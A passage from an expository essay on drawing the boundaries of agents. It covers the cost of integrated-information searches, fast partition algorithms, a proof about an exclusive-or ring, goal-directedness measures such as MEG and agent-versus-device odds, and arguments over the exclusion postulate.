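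Integrated information theory allows many more cuts than these, since its cuts can make more than two parts and have a direction. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work with 150 such cuts for four units. The same way of counting gives these numbers for larger networks:

| Units | Candidates | Pairs of candidate and two-way split | The theory's cuts of the full set alone | Numbers in the transition table |
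|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 25 | 150 | 64 |
| 5 | 31 | 90 | 1,061 | 160 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 28,501 | about 40 million | 10,240 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 1.74 billion | about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | about 21 million |

A computer that tested a billion cuts a second would need more than 40 years to test every cut of the full set of twenty units, and there are over a million smaller candidates. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which form about 8 × 10⁹⁰ candidates. Rajpal and colleagues faced the same growth with their simulated species, so they scored only samples of the possible groups.

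The last column gives the number of probabilities needed before scoring starts, one for each unit in each state of the network. To measure them, a researcher has to put the network into every state, and repeat each trial many times if the units are noisy.

PyPhi does the search exactly, and Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *PyPhi*, put its practical limit at about 10 to 12 units. The running time grows roughly in proportion to n × 53ⁿ. On 32 processor cores, finding the maximum took about 1 second for a ring of three noisy units, 16 seconds for five and 2.75 hours for seven. These times are for the 2014 version of the theory, which required the software to recompute a candidate's whole internal structure after every cut. The current φ_s takes less computation, but Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, still puts the limit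 of exact evaluation at roughly a dozen units.

### Finding the weakest cut without trying them all

For some scores there is a fast way to find a candidate's least damaging cut. It works when the loss is *submodular*, which is a form of diminishing returns. If a set X lies inside a larger set Y, adding a unit z raises the function f at least as much for X as for Y:

f(X ∪ {z}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {z}) − f(Y)

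Entropy has this property. A second thermometer in a room adds less new information than the first did, and a third adds less again.

Hidaka and Oizumi (2017), in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, measured the loss under a two-way cut by the mutual information between the two sides. This loss inherits submodularity from entropy. It is also symmetric, since it doesn't matter which side one names first. For symmetric submodular functions, an algorithm by Maurice Queyranne finds the minimum:

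1. Start with any unit and add the others one at a time, always choosing the one most closely tied to the units already added.
2. Take the last two units. Of all the cuts that separate them, none has a lower loss than the cut that isolates the very last unit. Record that cut.
3. Merge the two units into one and start again.
4. When only one merged unit remains, choose the best of the recorded cuts.

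If the best overall cut separates the last two units, the recorded cut is just as good. If it keeps them together, merging them does not rule it out. The number of evaluations grows with the cube of n. Twenty units require 2,679 evaluations, while there are 524,287 possible two-way cuts.

Hidaka and Oizumi found that the algorithm's results matched those of an exhaustive search for up to 16 units. For 40 units the algorithm took about a second, while they estimated that an exhaustive search would take 123 days. For 1,000 units the algorithm took 2.7 hours. Searching for cuts into more parts takes longer, and the time for three parts grows as the sixth power of the number of units.

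Mutual information between two halves at one moment only measures how strongly they are correlated. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, therefore tried the algorithm on two other measures, stochastic interaction and geometric integrated information, which compare past and present states and come closer to the theory's idea of integration. Neither is submodular, so the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to find the best cut. In networks of 14 units, it found the best cut every time for stochastic interaction. For geometric integrated information, it succeeded every time in random networks and 97% of the time in networks made of two unconnected halves.

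When the method failed, the loss it reported was close to the true minimum, but it split off a single unit instead of separating the halves. The larger networks, of 20 and 50 units, were too big for an exhaustive search, so Kitazono and colleagues ran a long randomized search, which ended at the same cuts.

In *Information integration in large brain networks*, Toker and Sommer (2019) tried to avoid cuts that isolate one unit by dividing each cut's loss by the entropy of the part with less entropy, then choosing the cut with the lowest result. Kitazono and colleagues had already pointed out that this kind of division breaks submodularity even for mutual information. Queyranne's algorithm, which relies on submodularity, found the right cut in only 3 of 100 small networks.

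Toker and Sommer instead treat the correlations between the units' recorded activity as connection strengths and discard the weak ones at a series of cutoffs. At each cutoff, a standard method called spectral clustering splits the network into two groups of similar size with little connection between them. They calculate the divided loss for each split and keep the split with the lowest. This method is not guaranteed to find the best cut, but it found the exact best cut in 95 of the 100 small networks.

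The method did less well on electrical recordings from two monkeys. It found the best cut in 46 of 112 sets of 14 electrodes for one animal and 67 of 112 for the other. In large simulated networks made of two disconnected halves, its split closely resembled the true one in 37 of 40 networks with 50 units, but in only 10 of 40 with 300. In all of them, the loss from its split was close to the loss from the true one, so many different cuts must have had nearly the same loss.

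### Skipping most of the candidates

Even with a faster way to score each candidate, there are 2ⁿ − 1 candidates to score. The wiring alone rules some out, because φ_s is zero unless every unit in the candidate can influence every other, at least indirectly. The same was true of the 2014 score, and PyPhi skips every candidate that fails this test.

The number of candidates this test rules out depends on the network. In a one-way ring of twenty units where each receives input only from the next, the only candidates left are the whole ring and the twenty single units. If each unit also receives input from the one after that, the candidates left are the single units and the 15,127 sets that never omit two adjacent units. In a network where every unit connects to every other, the test rules out nothing.

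Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2020), in *Efficient search for informational cores in complex systems*, introduced a much more powerful shortcut for substitute measures. It searches for sets whose loss under their weakest cut is a local maximum. It cuts the whole system at its weakest point, then cuts each part at its own weakest point, continuing down to single units. For twenty units, this leaves 19 sets of two or more units to score.

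The search can ignore every other set because each has units on both sides of one of these cuts. Suppose the weakest cut of a set loses 2 bits, and a smaller set inside it has units on both sides of that cut. The same cut separates fewer units in the smaller set, so it loses at most 2 bits there, and the smaller set can't score higher than the larger one. This argument works only if removing units never increases the loss, which is true of mutual information. Queyranne's algorithm can find each cut, so the whole search takes polynomial time.

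A related algorithm measures connections by their strength in both directions. *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness* applies it to networks of human brain regions and explains it with a toy network of ten nodes. The strongest core in the toy network is {E, F, I, J}, which lies inside a weaker core, {B, E, F, I, J}. The algorithm keeps both, although the exclusion postulate would allow only one.

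### Which shortcuts work for φ_s

Of these methods, only the connectivity test applies to φ_s itself. The others start from recordings of a system's activity and average over its states, as A* does but φ_s does not. The core search also fails for φ_s because a larger candidate can score lower just because it includes noisy units. A small candidate with units on both sides of a larger one's weakest cut might therefore still have the highest φ_s.

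Another obstacle is that the theory chooses its cut by dividing each loss by the number of severed connections. A search for the smallest undivided loss can only overstate the score if it misses the best cut, but a search for φ_s can overstate or understate it. In the three-unit PyPhi example, a search that found only the next-best cut would return 1 instead of 2.

Newer substitutes can handle larger systems. *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems* (2025) introduces a measure computed by convex optimization, in which any local minimum is also the global minimum. The measure reflects states of consciousness in recordings from macaques and mice. But it scores a chosen set of variables, so finding a boundary with it would still require comparing sets.

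Researchers can also shrink the problem by choosing larger units. *Integrated information theory reveals the potential role of the posterior parietal cortex* uses 12 brain regions, which give only 4,095 candidates, but then no boundary can divide a region.

Nobody can check whether a substitute selects the same set of units as φ_s in a large network, because that would require knowing which set has the highest φ_s. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* compares several substitutes with exact values of the 2014 score in 2,032 random networks of three to six units. Agreement at that size is weak evidence about a brain, because large networks can contain structures that can't exist among six units.

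### A proof in place of a search

Mayeux avoids the search by proving which candidate has the highest φ_s. The network is a ring of n units, each on or off. At every step, a unit turns on if an odd number of units among itself and the next two clockwise are on. Mayeux proves that if n is at least 8 and not divisible by 3, the whole ring has a higher φ_s than any part of it, in every state. The theorem as printed puts φ_s above 4 for the whole ring and below 4 for every part. The proof shows that the whole ring's φ_s is at least 4, which is enough because every part's is below 4.

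The proof reduces the calculation of probabilities to counting units. Suppose a cut replaces one of a unit's inputs with a fair coin toss. Because the unit computes an exclusive-or, its next state also becomes a fair coin toss, whatever its other inputs are. The probability of its correct next state falls from 1 to 1/2, and losing a second input doesn't lower it further. Mayeux calls such a unit damaged. If a cut damages D units, the probability of the ring's next state falls from 1 to 1/2ᴰ, so the loss is log₂ 2ᴰ = D ibits, and one can find D by counting the damaged units from the wiring.

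The same count works for causes only if each state of the ring has exactly one possible predecessor. This fails when n is divisible by 3, because the repeating pattern on, on, off and the all-off state both lead to the all-off state.

What remains is to find the cut with the least damage per severed connection. For a ring of eight, Mayeux's results give the following limits:

| Damaged units | Connections severed | Damage per connection |
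|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 2 | at most 16 | at least 0.125 |
| 3 | at most 26 | at least 0.115 |
| 4, in one particular cut | 36 | 0.111 |

The cut in the last row divides the ring into arcs of two, three and three units. It severs every connection between arcs except those from the second arc to the first. No cut that damages three units or fewer does as little damage per connection as this one, so the cut that sets the ring's φ_s must damage at least four. The ring therefore scores at least 4. The proof extends the comparison to every larger ring.

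Parts of the ring score less than the whole because leaving out even one unit creates a place where a cut does less damage. In the complete ring, severing the inputs of a long arc damages its last two units, since both take input from units beyond its end. If the candidate lacks the unit just beyond the end, the cut damages at most the last one. Cutting off half of such a candidate severs many connections but damages at most one unit. Mayeux concludes that a part of k units scores at most 4k/(k + 1), which is always below 4. A part of seven units, for example, scores at most 3.5.

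Mayeux fixed the statements and a plan, then had language-model assistants write the proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The part showing that the whole scores higher than its parts takes about 7,200 lines. Mayeux's definitions give a single unit a score of zero, whereas the theory counts all of the unit's information. In this ring, that information is at most 1 ibit, so the result still holds.

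This is the first proof of where the boundary falls in a network of unlimited size, but it depends on special features of the ring. An exclusive-or unit loses exactly half its certainty when it loses any input. A neuron that fires when enough of its inputs are active might lose anything from none to a great deal, depending on how many other inputs are active. Ordinary networks don't allow this kind of simplification, but He and colleagues found a similar one for small networks of exclusive-or units, where only six of the 150 cuts can matter.

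A proof also requires finding a candidate first. Mayeux found the ring by calculating small examples, which can mislead. Some of the early searches skipped cuts that do a lot of damage and so missed the true minimum. Mayeux also expected Φ, the measure of internal structure, to grow far faster with the size of the ring than it does. The theorem treats the ring as the whole universe. If the ring were connected to other units, larger candidates would have to be compared too, and the proof doesn't cover them.

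The result also depends on the version of the theory. Mayeux formalized the 2023 definitions. Under the 2025 formula of Mayner and colleagues, the ring would contain no complex. Nothing in it is random, so the whole and all its parts would score 0, as in the three-unit example.

### Whether a boundary nobody can compute is definite

A finite network with a fixed transition table has a finite number of candidates and cuts, so unless there is a tie, one candidate scores highest whether or not anyone can find it. For example, the forty-unit ring already had a highest-scoring candidate before Mayeux's proof.

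Defenders of integrated information theory can therefore say that the amount of computation the search takes is a problem for scientists and has no bearing on what is conscious, because a brain doesn't have to run the search to have a boundary. *Integrated information theory* (2026) describes the algorithm as a tool for researchers and says the theory does not imply that consciousness is itself algorithmic. Albantakis and colleagues require that an experience exist independently of any observer, so its existence could hardly depend on whether an observer can complete the search.

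This defense works for an exactly specified network, but for real networks researchers have to measure the probabilities. He and colleagues show that small errors in those measurements can greatly change φ_s. The theory uses one quantity to select a cut and another to calculate φ_s, so φ_s can jump when an arbitrarily small change to a network changes which cut is selected. In one four-unit network, a tiny drop in one unit's reliability reduced φ_s from 1.13 to 0.33 bits. They found 849 such jumps when they varied 400 random networks, and 99% of them changed φ_s by 25% or more.

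With one of the four units unrecorded, the data could be compatible with any φ_s from 0 to 1.13. Recording the other three for longer would not narrow this range. In the example of a jump, the winning candidate stayed the same, so the boundary may be steadier than the score. But candidates with close scores could easily swap ranks.

If the theory is right and the table is exact, there is a definite fact about where the boundary lies, but it may be impossible to establish by experiment. A theory of what consciousness is can tolerate that, though the claim about the back of the cortex then depends on arguments about wiring and on substitute measures. It is a much bigger problem for a biologist who wants a procedure for finding individuals. The attraction of a rule was that two people who applied it to the same data would agree, and with shortcuts they may not. When Toker and Sommer ran a ten-day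 randomized search on one monkey's recordings, they found two cuts that divided the cortex in quite different places but had the same loss, slightly lower than that of the cut from spectral clustering.

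## Using goal-directedness as the score

A clock's current state perfectly predicts its future, and Mayeux's ring of exclusive-or units is highly integrated, but neither pursues a goal. To find agents, we need a score that rises with goal-directedness. Several such measures exist, but all were designed for systems whose boundaries were already drawn. When they are used to draw the boundary, most have the same problem with size as A*, and which candidate scores highest also depends on which goals candidates are allowed to have.

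### How MEG scores one mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. It introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much attributing goals improves those predictions.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability. The mouse observes which and moves one way. The calculation has four steps:

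1. Draw a causal model, here with three variables: the cheese's position, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. Name the *decision variable*, which is the move, and propose a utility function, which is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For every average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. A *policy* gives the probability of each move in each situation, and "as random as possible" means having the highest entropy.
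4. Pick the one of these policies that best predicts what the mouse does, and measure how far it beats a uniform guess.

The third step keeps the model from assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. Including every level of success means that a clumsy mouse can still count as goal-directed. For a single decision, the maximum entropy policies all have the form

p(move | situation) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the move in that situation)

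The number β is the *rationality parameter*. When β is 0, the mouse moves at random. As β grows, the mouse chooses the better move more reliably, and when β is negative, it prefers the worse move.

The score of an actual policy π for a utility function U is then

MEG = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(decision | what the system observes) − log (1 / number of options) ) ]

where π* ranges over the maximum entropy policies for U, the sum runs over the decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

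Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best π* also goes there 80% of the time, and the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is −0.50. For a uniform guess, the average is −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, which is the maximum for a choice between two options.

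MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG is never negative, because the uniform guess is itself one of the maximum entropy policies, and never exceeds the sum of log(number of options) over all the decisions. A system reaches the upper limit if it follows the only optimal policy or the only worst one, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. They accept this because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success, and note that such cases could be given a minus sign. Multiplying the utility function by a nonzero constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the score. A system that cannot affect its utility scores 0.

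For a series of moves, the method finds the maximum entropy policy by working backwards from the last move. It then adjusts β until the model gets the same average utility as the real system. Prediction improves steadily up to a single best β, so the search cannot get stuck at a worse value. The method needs access to the environment because it has to try policies that the system never followed. Recordings alone are not enough, which is a serious limitation for studying a wild ant colony.

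### Two mice with nothing to do with each other

MEG takes the decision variables as given. MacDermott and colleagues call them "hypothesised" and don't propose searching for the best set. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that this and other recent definitions of agents do not formally consider groups. But the formula does allow a search. One could treat each variable that might be a decision as a unit, score every nonempty set of these units, and accept the highest-scoring set. With n units, this requires solving a planning problem for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 sets.

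Two mice in separate rooms are enough to test this idea. Each has its own cheese and cannot affect the other. Mouse A goes to its cheese 80% of the time and mouse B 60% of the time. This example isn't from the 2024 paper, but the scores follow from its formula, in nats:

| Candidate | Utilities simply added | Utilities weighted freely | Free weights, per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | **0.193** | 0.193 | **0.193** |
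| {B} | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| {A, B} | 0.165 | **0.213** | 0.106 |

In the first column, the pair's utility is the number of cheeses found minus the number missed. A maximum entropy policy has one rationality parameter, shared by both mice. The best-fitting policy predicts that each mouse finds its cheese 70% of the time. That is too low for A, whose moves now contribute 0.167 instead of 0.193, and too high for B, whose moves contribute −0.002, slightly worse than guessing at random. Mouse A alone therefore scores highest.

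In the second column, B's cheese can have less weight than A's. With a weight of about 0.29, the model predicts 80% for A and 60% for B, which matches their behavior exactly. The weight works as a second rationality parameter. The pair's score is now the sum of the two separate scores, so the pair scores higher than either mouse alone, although nothing connects them. Adding a third mouse would also raise the total unless it moved exactly at random. Even a mouse that tended to avoid cheese would raise it, with a negative weight.

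Simple addition keeps the mice apart only because their success rates differ. If both mice were right 80% of the time, the pair would score 0.385, twice as much as either alone. With A at 80%, the highest-scoring set includes B once B is right more than about 63% of the time. The boundary here therefore depends on whether the mice are similarly competent, regardless of whether they have anything to do with each other.

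Simply adding the two utilities isn't neutral either, because it assumes that a cheese is worth the same to both mice, and their behavior doesn't determine its relative value to each. Rescaling the whole utility function doesn't change MEG, but changing the relative scale of its parts can change it a lot. If B's utility were recorded in units about 3.4 times as large, which multiplies its values by 0.29, the pair would have the highest score.

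MEG grows in this way because it measures evidence. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and note that a larger decision problem gives more opportunity to observe this evidence. Evidence from separate sources accumulates, which is reasonable for judging how likely it is that a given system has goals, but is no reason to think the sources belong to one system.

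### Why an average doesn't help much

Dividing by size was one of the corrections for A*, and here it restores mouse A, as the last column of the table shows. But when scores simply add up, a group's average can't exceed its best member's score, so dividing by size always selects a single decision or a tie.

Suppose a mouse looks for cheese every morning and every evening. It always succeeds in the morning and succeeds 80% of the time in the evening. With free weights, its two decisions together score 0.886, or 0.443 each, while the morning decision alone scores 0.693. Choosing the highest score per decision therefore makes the morning mouse the agent and the evening mouse part of its environment.

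Simple mechanisms can score even higher than animals. A mousetrap that snaps whenever something touches it, and at no other time, perfectly fits a utility function that rewards snapping when touched and staying open otherwise. It scores 0.693 for its one decision, far more than the mouse with an 80% success rate. Dividing by the highest possible score instead of the number of decisions would give every perfectly predictable part a score of 1, including both the trap and a chess player who never makes a mistake.

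A cut correctly separates the two mice. With free weights, the pair scores no more than the sum of its members, so splitting it doesn't lower the total score. Whether a cut can also keep a real agent together depends on the utility functions.

### What counts as a goal

Often a system's goal is unknown. MacDermott and colleagues then score the system against a class of utility functions and keep the highest score. One way to specify the class is to name *target variables*, the things the system might care about, and allow every utility function of them. For the mouse and its one piece of cheese, the scale of the utility function doesn't matter, so there are effectively three possibilities: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or is indifferent.

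The choice of targets can decide the boundary. If the only target is A's cheese, {A} and {A, B} tie at 0.193, because the model of a pair that cares only about A's cheese has B moving at random. If both cheeses are targets, the pair scores highest, at 0.213. If the only target is B's cheese, {B} scores highest, alone or tied with the pair, at 0.020.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if the class of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic system has the highest possible goal-directedness with respect to its own actions. For example, a system that always turns left maximizes a utility function that rewards turning left. They therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would not be very insightful.

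The argument extends to systems that behave partly at random. For any such system, define the utility of an action in a situation as the logarithm of the probability with which the system takes it there. Under that utility function, the system's own policy is the maximum entropy policy for its level of success, so the model predicts it as well as any model could. For an unrestricted class, then,

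MEG = Σ ( log(number of options) − H(decision | what the system observes) )

where H is entropy in nats. The formula no longer refers to a goal. It measures how predictable the actions are from the observations, and it has two awkward consequences for anyone choosing a boundary:

- Every term is zero or more, so the score is monotone, like A*. The set of all decisions always comes first, sometimes tied with smaller sets.
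- The score of any set is exactly the sum of the scores of its decisions, so no cut ever loses anything. The cut that separated two unrelated mice would also separate one mouse's first step from its second.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by leaving the system's own actions out of the targets, and mention that one could instead penalize complicated utility functions. This works well for a fixed system, but when the boundary moves, the list of actions changes too. B's move is part of the environment when the candidate is A, so it could be a target, but it is one of the candidate's own actions when the candidate is the pair. The two candidates would then be scored against different classes of goals. One can fix the targets in advance for all candidates, as with the two cheeses, but that choice already settles part of the answer.

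The problem gets worse if the search also chooses the targets. A theorem in the same paper shows that if a system's decisions affect a distant target only through nearer variables, its MEG for the nearer variables is at least as high as its MEG for the distant target. MacDermott and colleagues point out that evidence of an agent pursuing something a week away will therefore already appear in what it brings about by tomorrow. So a search for the highest score tends to select immediate effects as the targets, even for an agent that cares only about next week.

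The paper's experiments show how much MEG depends on the class of utility functions. They used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent must reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. For one version of the agent, which moved at random a tenth of the time, MEG was 2.4 with the environment's own reward as the utility function and 26.1 with a neural network searching for the best-fitting one.

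In another experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy and MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges:

| Length of the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly fell as the task became easier, because more policies did well and success was therefore weaker evidence of a goal. The other score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those mattered. In the first row, the search found a worse utility function than the true reward, although the network should have been able to represent something close to it. The method guarantees only a lower bound, so the search could reverse the order of two candidates with nearly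 equal scores by underestimating one more than the other.

Jørgensen and colleagues' definition has a related problem. It counts a variable as an agent if it responds rationally to some utility function, so anything is an agent with a constant utility function, because every action is then equally good. MEG gives such cases 0, since only random behavior follows from a constant utility. Jørgensen and colleagues instead require a *non-trivial* agent to behave differently in at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. That excludes a system whose behavior never changes, but the mousetrap could pass if its response adapts when someone alters how it is wired to the thing that touches it. The condition only determines whether something is an agent, so it can't rank candidates.

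### Agent or device

An older measure compares goal-directedness with rule-following, a more demanding alternative than random behavior. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that a system is an agent, which acts to achieve something, rather than a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs. They define a collection of possible agents and a collection of possible devices, and start with even odds between the two. They then update the odds by how well each collection predicted the system's observed actions.

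They tested this with a triangle moving through a grid that contained four balloons. The agents each wanted to reach one of the balloons, with some rate of mistakes. The devices reacted only to the cell in front of them and their own last move. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each collection assigned to the triangle's path, so lower numbers mean better predictions:

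| Path | Devices | Agents | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

Comparing against devices avoids giving the mousetrap a high score, because a short rule predicts a mousetrap at least as well as a goal does. This is an advantage over MEG, which would also give a high score to the wall-following path if the class of utility functions were broad enough.

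The result still depends on which agents and devices the two collections contain. When the triangle set off for one balloon and then changed to another, agents with a fixed goal predicted the path worse than devices did, scoring 92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better. Agents that could change goals scored 30.3, much better than the devices. Enlarging the collection of devices instead favors devices. If it contains every computable rule, it also contains programs that simulate agents. Orseau and colleagues note that the extra length needed to describe an agent as a device then has a fixed limit, so the odds in favor of an agent are also limited, however much is observed.

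Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" from the start. Without that assumption, choosing the candidate with the highest probability of being an agent again combines unrelated things. Suppose that two triangles in separate grids each have odds of 9 to 1 in favor of being agents, a probability of 0.9. If they are treated as one system, which is either a pair of agents with a goal each or a pair of devices, their odds multiply to 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.988. The pair therefore scores higher than either triangle alone. If the pair had to share one goal and the triangles were heading for different balloons, it would look much less like an agent. The restriction to one goal therefore counts against combining them, as the single rationality parameter did for the two mice.

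A probability cannot exceed 1, but it still tends to grow. After a long observation, many candidates will have probabilities close to 1, which makes the differences between them hard to see.

### Performance relative to ability

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might search as hard as it can and still find the cheese only 60% of the time. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures such as MEG fail to separate a system's goal-directedness from its capabilities. They define goal-directedness as the use a system makes of the abilities it has:

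GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the system's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random actions, and R_c is the performance the system would achieve by using its abilities fully. A score of 1 means the system uses its abilities fully, regardless of how well it performs.

To estimate R_c, they tested eight language models on parts of a task and simulated how well each model would do on the whole task if it performed every part as well as it had in the tests. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the height of each block any number of times, with an error of about 10%. All the models measured blocks less often when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. The tests date from March and April 2025, and the best models already scored close to 1, so the scores are out of date. The models ranked similarly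 across four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about a system.

This ratio behaves like an average when used to score boundaries. Suppose mouse A finds its cheese 80% of the time and could not do better, while mouse B finds its cheese 60% of the time but could reach 80%. Random moves succeed half the time. A scores 0.3/0.3 = 1, B scores 0.1/0.3 = 0.33, and the pair scores 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Two unrelated systems together never score higher than the better one does alone. But if 60% were the best B could do, then A, B, the pair and the mousetrap would all score 1, and a maximizing rule could not choose among them. The ratio is 0/0 for a stone, which can do nothing.

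The measure is also hard to apply to an arbitrary set of ants. Everitt and colleagues measure goal-directedness only towards a goal given in the prompt, and only for tasks that split into parts. A researcher can test a language model on one part by asking it to estimate the height of a single block. To do the same for a set of ants, the researcher would need to give the set a goal and test its abilities separately from those of the other ants. This might work for clearing beads in front of a load, but only for sets that someone has already picked out as worth testing.

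### Whether there is anything objective to maximize

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that MEG gives odd results in some cases and cannot be computed in others. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one measures only how well a formal model fits a system. If they are right, the boundaries chosen by maximizing such a measure would depend partly on the model.

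Rajcic and Søgaard's odd cases are variations on the mouse example. In one there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of seeking cheese as any other. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. They say that every behavior then counts as equally goal-directed.

This is true but less serious than it sounds, because the score they all share is 0. The critics concede in a footnote that MEG is 0 when there is no cheese, but object that 0 is also the highest possible score in that case. MEG is also 0 in the black hole example if the utility depends only on whether the mouse falls in, because all policies then have the same average utility and the only maximum entropy policy is the random one. If the model also records the mouse's route, some utility function of the route might give a positive score. The result therefore depends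 on which variables the model includes, as MacDermott and colleagues had already acknowledged.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. If two descriptions of the goal predict the same behavior equally well, they give the candidate the same score, and it doesn't matter which is right. The vagueness matters when different descriptions rank the candidates differently, as simple addition and free weights did for the two mice.

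They consider MEG impossible to compute when two mice look for the same cheese and each sees the other's choice as it makes its own. The causal model then contains a loop, which MEG does not allow. They discuss treating the situation as a game, but the computation needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Part of this difficulty comes from the setup. If each mouse sees only the other's previous move, the loop disappears once the model has a separate variable for each moment. One can then score one mouse without solving a game, by holding the other's way of responding fixed as part of the environment. This is a standard way to treat an environment, but it causes a problem when comparing boundaries, because the same mouse is treated as a fixed mechanism when its partner is the candidate agent and as a pursuer of goals when the pair is the candidate. Most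 comparisons in an ant colony would have this problem, since nearly every member affects others.

One response to the criticism is to look inside the system for its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this works. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. But this is a hard test, since many different sets of weights can implement the same behavior.

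Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success by reading a model's internal activity while it worked. They gave text maps of mazes to the language model GPT-OSS-20B and asked it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. When a maze contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. From behavior alone, one could describe this as a mild desire for keys or as a failure to ignore a distraction.

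They then trained classifiers to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from its internal activity. The classifiers recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, along with several planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. Comparing a system's actions with its map can help distinguish a system that pursues its goal badly from one that pursues it well using a faulty map, which MEG cannot do from behavior alone.

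But Arghal and colleagues knew where to look because they had already decided that the language model was the agent. Their method therefore can't replace a rule for choosing the boundary. Someone applying it to ants would first have to decide whether to look for the map in one ant, in the colony, or in the colony plus its scent marks on the ground.

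## Whether things that act should have one boundary only

A researcher might find goals in an ant, in its colony, and in the colony together with its scent marks. A rule like the exclusion postulate would count only the highest-scoring of the three as an agent. In integrated information theory, the justification for this rule is that every experience is definite. Goals have no obvious property that would justify it in the same way. A firm can pursue a larger market share while one of its salespeople pursues a promotion, and the firm's goal is no reason to doubt that the salesperson has one too.

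Some researchers use integrated information without the theory of consciousness it comes from. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, for instance, uses it to describe what an autonomous agent needs, without committing to the claim that it measures consciousness. Researchers who use the score this way can't rely on the theory's axiom to justify exclusion, so they must either justify it on other grounds or drop it.

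### Reasons to allow only one agent

One argument for a single boundary comes from Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014). In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, they write that exclusion, which rules out overlapping complexes, "avoids multiple causation". They argue that if one part of a system belonged to several overlapping complexes, the difference it makes would be counted several times. Suppose ten packers each load 100 boxes a day, so that their firm loads 1,000. Adding the firm's boxes to the packers' boxes gives 2,000, because it counts each box twice.

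Exclusion also gives a single answer to who acted. When a clerk signs a contract, a regulator may want to know whether to hold the clerk or the firm responsible, and might welcome a rule that decides. Exclusion keeps the number of agents manageable too. Ten employees can form 1,023 groups, counting each person alone as a group, and if every group with a positive score were an agent, their office could contain that many agents. If no two agents may share a member, it contains at most ten.

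The argument about causes is weaker than it seems. Counting the same boxes twice is a mistake in addition, which one can avoid by adding at one level at a time. A wall and its bricks both have weight, and nobody infers that either the wall or the bricks do not exist. One can also divide the credit. Partial information decomposition, for example, separates what each member predicts alone from what only the members together predict. Once a researcher chooses a definition of these pieces, each bit counts once, and both the members and the group can have a share of the credit.

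Attributing an act to only one agent can also be wrong. Courts often hold an employee and an employer liable for the same act. If the firm scored higher than its employees, exclusion would imply that no employee ever acts, not even one who embezzles from the firm. Describing embezzlement requires two agents with conflicting goals, one inside the other. The employee may also belong to a family, a union and a choir. Because these groups share a member, exclusion would allow at most one of them to be an agent, and only if neither the employee nor the firm were one.

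So exclusion is useful only as a bookkeeping rule, which has us credit an act at just one level in each calculation and implies nothing about which agents exist.

### Winners inside simulated creatures and cells

Several research groups have applied integration scores to systems that act. Only some of them let the calculation choose the boundary:

| Acting system | Candidates scored | What chose the boundary |
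|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures with eight units | Every set of units | The calculation |
| Gene network with nine units | Every set of the eight units that receive feedback | The calculation |
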